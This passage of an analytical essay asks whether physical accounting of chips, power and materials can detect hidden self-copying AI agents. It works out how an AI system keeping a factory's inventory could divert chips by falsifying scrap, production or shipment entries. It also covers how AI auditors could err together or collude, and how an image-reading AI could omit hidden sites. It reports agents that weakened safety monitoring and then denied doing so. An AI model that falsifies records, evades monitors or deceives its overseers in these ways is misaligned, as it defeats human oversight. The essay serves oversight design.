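The reply about competition also assumes that the competitors keep operating. If governments agreed to halt AI development, the declared chips would be switched off or restricted while hidden agents continued to work. Those agents could then matter more than their share of the world's chips suggests, and their existence might make governments less willing to maintain the halt. But governments that could enforce a worldwide halt would probably also be better at keeping chips from hidden agents.

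The two sides disagree less about numbers than they appear to. Some people who expect self-copying agents to be very hard to eliminate do not expect them to acquire even 5 percent of the world's chips. They worry about a persistent population, comparable to a criminal network, that might become more dangerous as the models improve. Chip accounts are good evidence against an agent population using several percent of the world's computing, but almost no evidence against one using a few hundred servers.

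### Work that needs materials

The tasks described so far are reading, writing and programming. To build something physical, an AI system would also need land, machinery, materials and labour, which extra computing can only partly replace. Better planning may reduce the amount of concrete wasted, but concrete still has to arrive by truck and takes about four weeks to reach its design strength.

Robots do not remove this constraint. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that software can spread almost instantly, while each robot needs physical components, factories and workers, so production would take time to catch up even if the software for controlling robots improved overnight. If an AI built a hidden robot workforce, many suppliers would therefore have records of the motors, batteries and metal purchased for it, in addition to the chips.

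Physical accounting limits large construction projects, such as a secret chip factory, more tightly than it limits an AI's thinking. But a modest building could escape notice. A 2,000-square-metre building to house 10,000 H100s might take 1,000 cubic metres of concrete, about 125 mixer trucks, which no supplier would find strange for a warehouse.

An AI system could also pay people to do the physical work. A contractor hired through an ordinary company would buy the materials, obtain the permits and record every delivery, without knowing who had commissioned the building or what it was for. The records would account for all the materials, so an investigator would have to question the customer's identity or the building's stated purpose.

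## Whether the accounts hold when AI systems keep them

Conservation laws apply to energy and matter but not to the records kept of them. If 20 chips leave a factory, they must be somewhere, but the factory's database will still balance if whoever took them also changed the right entry. A human thief usually controls only some of the records, while an AI system that ran the factory, its warehouse and its accounts could write every entry about the missing chips.

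### How false books balance

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 chips. Ten fail their tests and go to the shredder, and 970 go to customers. The AI system that manages the inventory diverts the remaining 20 and records 30 chips as scrap. The account is then:

1,000 made − 30 scrapped − 970 shipped = 0

All the later records are true. The carrier delivers 970 chips, customs officers clear 970 and a data center installs 970. An auditor comparing these documents would find no disagreement, because the only false entry lists the missing chips as scrap, which nobody expects to see again. Someone outside the system's control would have to count the scrap to find the loss.

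Let P, S and Q be the true numbers of chips made, scrapped and shipped, P′, S′ and Q′ the recorded numbers, and d the number diverted. The chips themselves obey P = S + Q + d, and the books balance if P′ = S′ + Q′. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

d = (P − P′) + (S′ − S) + (Q′ − Q)

The false entries therefore have to add up to the number of hidden chips. In the example, the system overstated scrap by 20. It could instead have recorded only 980 chips as made, and an auditor counting the scrap would have found nothing wrong. Or it could have recorded 990 as shipped and put 20 dummies in the boxes. An auditor who checks production and scrap but not the shipments could still miss all 20.

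The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) alleges that a co-founder of a server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker conspired to send servers with restricted AI chips to China. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents named it as the final user. When inspectors were due, the conspirators allegedly filled the company's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, because the real servers had already gone to China.

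The manufacturer's compliance team audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, the broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then attached to the replicas while surveillance cameras recorded them. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

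If the allegations are true, the orders, the customer's paperwork and the number of boxes in the warehouse matched. Checking serial numbers might not have exposed the scheme either. But none of the replicas worked, so an inspector who tried to start one would have had good reason to test the rest. The scheme needed executives, brokers and a shipping company. An AI system that kept the records of both buyer and seller could write the false documents alone, though it would still need someone to build the replicas and carry them into the warehouse.

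### Where the trusted measurements have to be

The factory example extends to a whole supply chain. A measurement is independent if the party under inspection controls neither the instrument, nor the transmission of the reading, nor its interpretation. Physical accounts can then expose hidden activity on one condition:

Every route that compute, energy or hardware could take from a source to a hidden use must pass at least one independent measurement, and any diversion along that route must make the measurement differ from the accounts.

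Whoever keeps the records can hide a diversion if even one route lacks a measurement they cannot change. They can send goods along that route and adjust each entry on the way by the same amount. When every route has such a measurement, the false records must match at least one number that the falsifier cannot change. Even then, measurement error hides small losses, and hidden work on declared chips can leave a data center's power reading within its normal range.

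This condition makes oversight easier because people do not have to check every meter. A factory might have 500 internal counters but only five exits. If people can trust the count of chips made and the counts at the five exits, chips could not leave unnoticed even if all 500 internal counters were false. Diverted chips could still pile up inside the building, so inspectors would also need to count the stock now and then.

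However, the barrier must be complete. If it has 50 crossing points and each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. A second barrier further along the supply chain would help a great deal if its failures were independent of the first, since the chance of a gap in both would be about 16 percent. The best place for a barrier depends on the resource:

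| Resource | Where there are fewest crossing points | What people could measure there | Routes that avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fabrication and packaging plants | Wafers entering, working chips leaving, scrap | Chips sold before the barrier existed, gaming cards |
| Electricity | The walls of a known data center | Current in each supply cable, heat leaving the building | Sites that nobody has identified |
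| Construction materials | Makers of rare equipment, such as lithography machines and large turbines | Each machine and its destination | Concrete, steel and ordinary parts |

Chips are the easiest to account for because so few plants make them. Electricity can come from any generator, so monitoring the places that use it is easier than monitoring every source. Ordinary building materials have too many sources and too many users for either approach to be practical. A building for 10,000 H100s would need 1,000 cubic metres of concrete, containing about 300 tonnes of cement, which is less than a ten-millionth of the world's annual production. An overseer who wanted to stop a hidden chip factory would therefore do better to track the few machines that the factory could not do without.

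### How much of the record AI systems already write

Electricity grids offer the best recent evidence of AI systems taking over both operations and records. In July 2026 a Chinese company, Yalong River Hydropower, introduced an AI platform at a 10-gigawatt base that combines hydropower, wind and solar power. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the platform handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading. One system is therefore involved in producing the figures for expected, scheduled, actual and sold electricity, which an auditor would normally want to compare with one another.

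Faster work also leaves less time for people to notice mistakes. Planning the base's operations around the flow of water used to take one to two hours of collecting weather data, revising the forecast and validating the plan. The model has cut that to about ten minutes. Xinhua also reports that the accuracy of the inflow forecasts has improved by around 5 percent, so the company has good reason to keep using the model.

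*电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) describes an AI dispatcher that Hangzhou's grid company uses for more than 20 tasks. Staff type in a problem, such as an overloaded substation, and the system proposes a way to reroute the power. Human dispatchers still issue the instructions, based on its plan. The system also has data on how the city's 505 substations and 9,517 lines connect, and can trace a company's electricity supply with one click. That used to require enquiries in several departments and a manual check, which was slow but gave several people a chance to notice a customer who did not belong on the grid.

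American grid operators appear more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents AI as decision support that gives human operators insights and recommendations. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is still testing control-room tools with Amazon's cloud business, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, and a researcher at the lab says the aim is to augment human oversight. Amazon is one of the largest owners of data centers, so if utilities used such tools to look for undeclared computing, it would be both the supplier and one of the companies under inspection.

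Some automation already works too quickly for a person to approve each step. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and that the technology is making the grid run second by second, much faster than people can respond. People can check such a system only afterwards, from its records or from separate instruments.

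Regulators do not know how widely utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The next month, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, petitioned for a similar inquiry. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that he asked about AI in metering infrastructure and the level of human oversight. Tong said the state's utilities were certainly using AI, but the extent was not public. An overseer needs to know how far metering relies on AI before deciding which meters belong in a trusted barrier.

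AI is also spreading through the fuel supply. The state-owned company China Energy has deployed more than 100 AI agents in coal mining, power generation, chemicals, transport and hydrogen, according to ECNS's *China Energy deploys 100+ AI agents across industrial chain, boosting productivity* (2026). All of them run on the company's own language model. Driverless trucks work around the clock at some of its opencast mines, and one large coal-fired power plant has cut its daily manual tasks by 91.8 percent. An auditor can compare the amounts of coal mined, trucked and burned, but that comparison would be worth much less if agents built on the same model recorded all three figures.

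In chip factories, automated carriers move the wafers and software logs each processing step. Accounting firms use machine learning to pick out unusual entries, although a human auditor still signs the accounts. Other checks are still made without AI systems. A customs officer can open a crate, and a gas supplier has its own meter on the pipeline to a power plant. When two power companies trade electricity, they often each have a meter at the point of exchange. Such checks could limit hidden AI activity, provided that their owners do not hand them over to the AI systems that run everything else.

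### When the sensors themselves are in doubt

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine how hard it is in general to oversee an AI system through sensors. They imagine a vault with cameras and machinery that protect a diamond. An AI system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another lets the thief leave a fake diamond or tamper with the cameras. If the videos look the same, people have no basis for preferring the plan that protects the diamond.

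They could ask the AI system whether the diamond is still there. Its predictions depend on what will happen in the vault, so in some sense it has the answer. The obvious way to train it to give that answer is to use simple situations in which people already know the truth. But the system could score perfectly in that training either by reporting its own information about the diamond or by reporting what a person watching the video would believe. The two answers would differ only when someone had tampered with the vault in a way people couldn't detect. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which way of answering the training would produce.

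"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", which imagines an AI guarding a diamond, calls it sensible to install many independent sensors, perhaps with cameras watching each other, but argues against relying on them. They might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated AI, and nobody could know in advance that they would work. The report also describes it as dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. It favors a training method that removes the incentive to deceive people.

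Physical accounting is a form of the approach they find insufficient, though it has an advantage over cameras. A thief has to replace a diamond only once, but hidden chips keep drawing power, and every false reading must agree with the fuel, the heat and any other measurement of the same flow. The objection about sophisticated systems still applies. Accounting might work well against one year's AI systems and fail against later ones, and a long run of balanced books would look the same whether it was working or failing.

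OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so, and that one of them then falsely denied it.

Interpretation is another weak point, even when the instrument works. People cannot regularly examine satellite images of the whole planet, so an AI system is likely to decide which ones they see. The owner of a hidden site might then try to fool that system. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) addresses such threats and cites research on patterned patches that camouflage objects from aerial detectors, and on backdoors in models that analyse satellite images. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker builds into a model, such as overlooking anything that carries a certain mark.

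The AI system that reads the images might also leave out a site deliberately. If it screened a million images and failed to report 20 that showed hidden data centers, people who re-examined 1,000 of the rejected images at random would have only a 2 percent chance of seeing any of the 20. Mixing in images of known data centers would test whether the system can recognize a data center but not whether it reports every one it finds, since a system hiding particular sites could report all the others correctly. It would be more useful to have a second AI system read the same images, such as an older model or one from a rival developer. The second system would have to receive the images directly from the satellite operator, because the first could alter any copies it passed on.

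### Whether AI auditors would err together

The natural response is to have other AI systems check the accounts. They could compare far more records than people can, and a second auditor might catch what the first one missed. How much it adds depends on how often both make the same mistakes. If each auditor misses a fraction m of false accounts, and their misses have a correlation of r, both will miss:

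m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each auditor's miss rate m is 10 percent and their misses are uncorrelated, the two together miss 1 percent. That rises to 5.5 percent with a correlation of 0.5, and to 10 percent with a correlation of 1, where the second auditor adds nothing.

Several things could make auditors' errors more correlated. Two copies of a model have the same blind spots, and models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text. Auditors may also depend on the same equipment. China Southern Power Grid (2026) has developed a single operating system, PowerAtomOS, to connect and manage hundreds of millions of devices on its network. A common system makes the devices easier to maintain, but one flaw could distort the readings from all of them and mislead every auditor who relies on those readings.

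Separate AI systems can also produce bad results without sharing a flaw or intending harm. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and gradually increased the number of operators with AI. The grid's performance began to decline because the operators with AI made unexpected decisions and those without it struggled to respond. This is a reason to test AI systems together as well as one at a time, although the experiment did not involve auditing.

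Collusion would be worse than shared error, because colluding auditors could fail on exactly the cases that matter. Copies of a model might recognise each other's work and cooperate without exchanging messages, if each could predict what the others would do. An overseer can make this harder by choosing auditors from different developers, keeping them from communicating and rewarding them for each false entry they find. These measures don't guarantee that the auditors will stay honest, and a model that can deceive people might notice that its reward depends on what people can confirm.

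Even an untrustworthy AI auditor can be useful, though, because people can check its accusations. If it says that a scrap bin holds 10 chips and not 30, somebody can walk over and count them. A report that all is well gives people nothing so specific to check. If people confirm each accusation before an overseer acts on it, the overseer has to trust the auditors only when none of them reports a problem. Even then, a single honest auditor with access to the right measurements would be enough to reveal one.

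### Sealed instruments, surprise visits and rivals

One defence is to keep the essential instruments simple. A sealed meter that only measures current and displays a total gives an AI system fewer ways to interfere than a networked device that accepts software updates. People can also take a simple meter to a laboratory and check it against a standard. But such equipment is not yet ready for use against a determined opponent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists research problems that include suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and ways to recognise code written to fool an auditor who re-runs part of a declared job. Seals also don't protect against a flaw the instrument had when it left the factory. A chip maker can sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, which leaves the visible layout intact.

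Human inspectors can check the goods directly instead of relying on the records. They should arrive without notice, because in the dummy server case the conspirators allegedly prepared the replicas before an inspection they knew was coming. An AI system that booked the inspectors' travel or chose the sites would have the same advance warning, so people would need to choose the sites themselves, perhaps by rolling dice. Inspectors should also bring their own instruments. At the factory in the example, a surprise count of the scrap on any day the system diverted chips would reveal the false entry.

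A separate smuggling case shows both the strength and the weakness of human checks. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand in May 2025. Federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Anyone who inspected the boxes later might have believed the new labels, but the agent had seen the workers put them on. Inspectors also need to be independent of the people who want a clean report. Prosecutors charged another man with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them to conceal that the chips were going to China.

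Rival parties can check each other's accounts independently, without a government inspector. A customer who pays for 990 chips wants to receive 990, so a seller cannot easily overstate its shipments. Under a treaty, the United States could keep its own meter on a Chinese data center, and China could keep one on an American data center. An AI system trying to falsify the account would have to deceive or win over both sides.

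This protection lasts only while the rivals' interests conflict. In the dummy-server case, the buyer and senior people at the seller allegedly worked together, and each supplied documents that supported the other's story. Two rival companies might also get their accounting AI from the same developer, in which case copies of one model would keep both companies' books even though the owners were still competing.

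### The odds of never being caught

Time should also favour the inspectors. Someone who wants to stay hidden has to pass every check, whereas the inspectors need to succeed only once. If each check has a probability p of exposing the hidden activity and the checks are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a weekly check had only a 5 percent chance of detecting hidden activity, a concealer would have a 7 percent chance of escaping detection for a year and almost no chance of escaping it for five. If inspectors keep the original readings where nobody can alter them, they can also re-examine them later with better software, so a concealer would have to anticipate methods that do not exist yet.

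The formula is least reliable when the checks have a common weakness. Let q be the probability that the concealer has found a flaw that defeats all of them. The chance of escape becomes:

q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)ⁿ

This never falls below q, however many checks follow. A check can also succeed without anyone acting on it. The responsible people may lack the authority to enter a site, or may get so many false alarms that they ignore a real one. If a fraction a of the findings leads to action, p in the original formula falls to a × p.

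| Weekly checks with a 5 percent chance of detection | Chance of escape after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, with every finding acted on | 7 percent | Less than 0.001 percent |
| A 20 percent chance of a flaw that defeats every check | 26 percent | 20 percent |
| Action on one finding in ten | 77 percent | 27 percent |

A capable AI system could make a common flaw more likely. It might practise on a copy of the monitoring equipment and act only after finding a method that works. An inspector's past success against less careful opponents would then be weak evidence about p. Secretly changing the equipment or choosing the checks at random would make that practice less useful.

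Repeated checks also do little to catch something that happens only once. After the 20 chips have left the factory and the shredder has destroyed the real scrap, further audits of the factory cannot recover the missing count. Inspectors could detect the chips once someone switched them on, but only if they checked the new site. Some concealers also need to hide only briefly. An AI system that needed eight weeks to finish a task would have a 66 percent chance of escaping the weekly checks in the first row of the table until it was done.

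### When AI systems build the new factories

All of this assumes that people know where the sources are. A barrier around today's chip plants would not cover a plant that opened next year, and fast growth makes such omissions more likely. If a barrier had 50 crossing points and the number grew by half every year, it would have about 380 after five years. Inspectors who covered all 50 at the start and could cover 10 percent more each year would then cover about 80.

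Even a short delay in inspection would matter. If inspectors arrived three months after a new factory started production, and it made 30,000 chips a month, it would already have made 90,000. If each were equivalent to one H100, the chips could fill a 90-megawatt data center. The inspectors could ask for the factory's production records, but the AI system that ran the factory would have written them.

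Planning and approval are speeding up as well. The US Department of Energy is funding several AI projects for the grid, including an "agentic grid engine". In POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says that AI can run the studies required to connect a data center, which now take months or years, "literally in minutes". China Southern Power Grid has demonstrated an agent that writes a plan for a distribution network in ten minutes. A connection application is one of the few points at which a developer has to disclose a large new load to somebody outside the project. If one AI system prepared the application and another approved it, a person might never look at the site.

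Existing AI-run sites will also expand. Xinhua reports that the Yalong base should reach 78 gigawatts by 2035, almost eight times the capacity the platform manages today. If the company puts the new dams, turbines and solar panels under the same platform, a single system would supply the accounts for a growing share of the region's electricity. Buyers' meters would still record what the base delivered, but not electricity used inside it.

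Hidden factories would still depend on the rest of the economy for a long time. A chip plant needs lithography machines, so an overseer who tracked every such machine could find the plant without knowing where to look. This method would stop working if AI-run factories began making their own lithography machines. The overseer would then have to track the parts and materials used to make them. Each step back along the supply chain would involve more suppliers and less specialized goods, until tracking them became as hard as tracking cement.

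Governments could require every new chip factory or large power plant to have independent measurements in place before it starts operating. Inspectors would count wafers entering and chips leaving a factory from the first one onward, so they would have no earlier production to reconstruct. The rule would delay valuable projects whenever inspectors were in short supply, and owners would press for exemptions. Overseers would also need a way to find builders who never applied for permission, so they would still want people, or AI systems they had reason to trust, to search satellite images for unreported factories.
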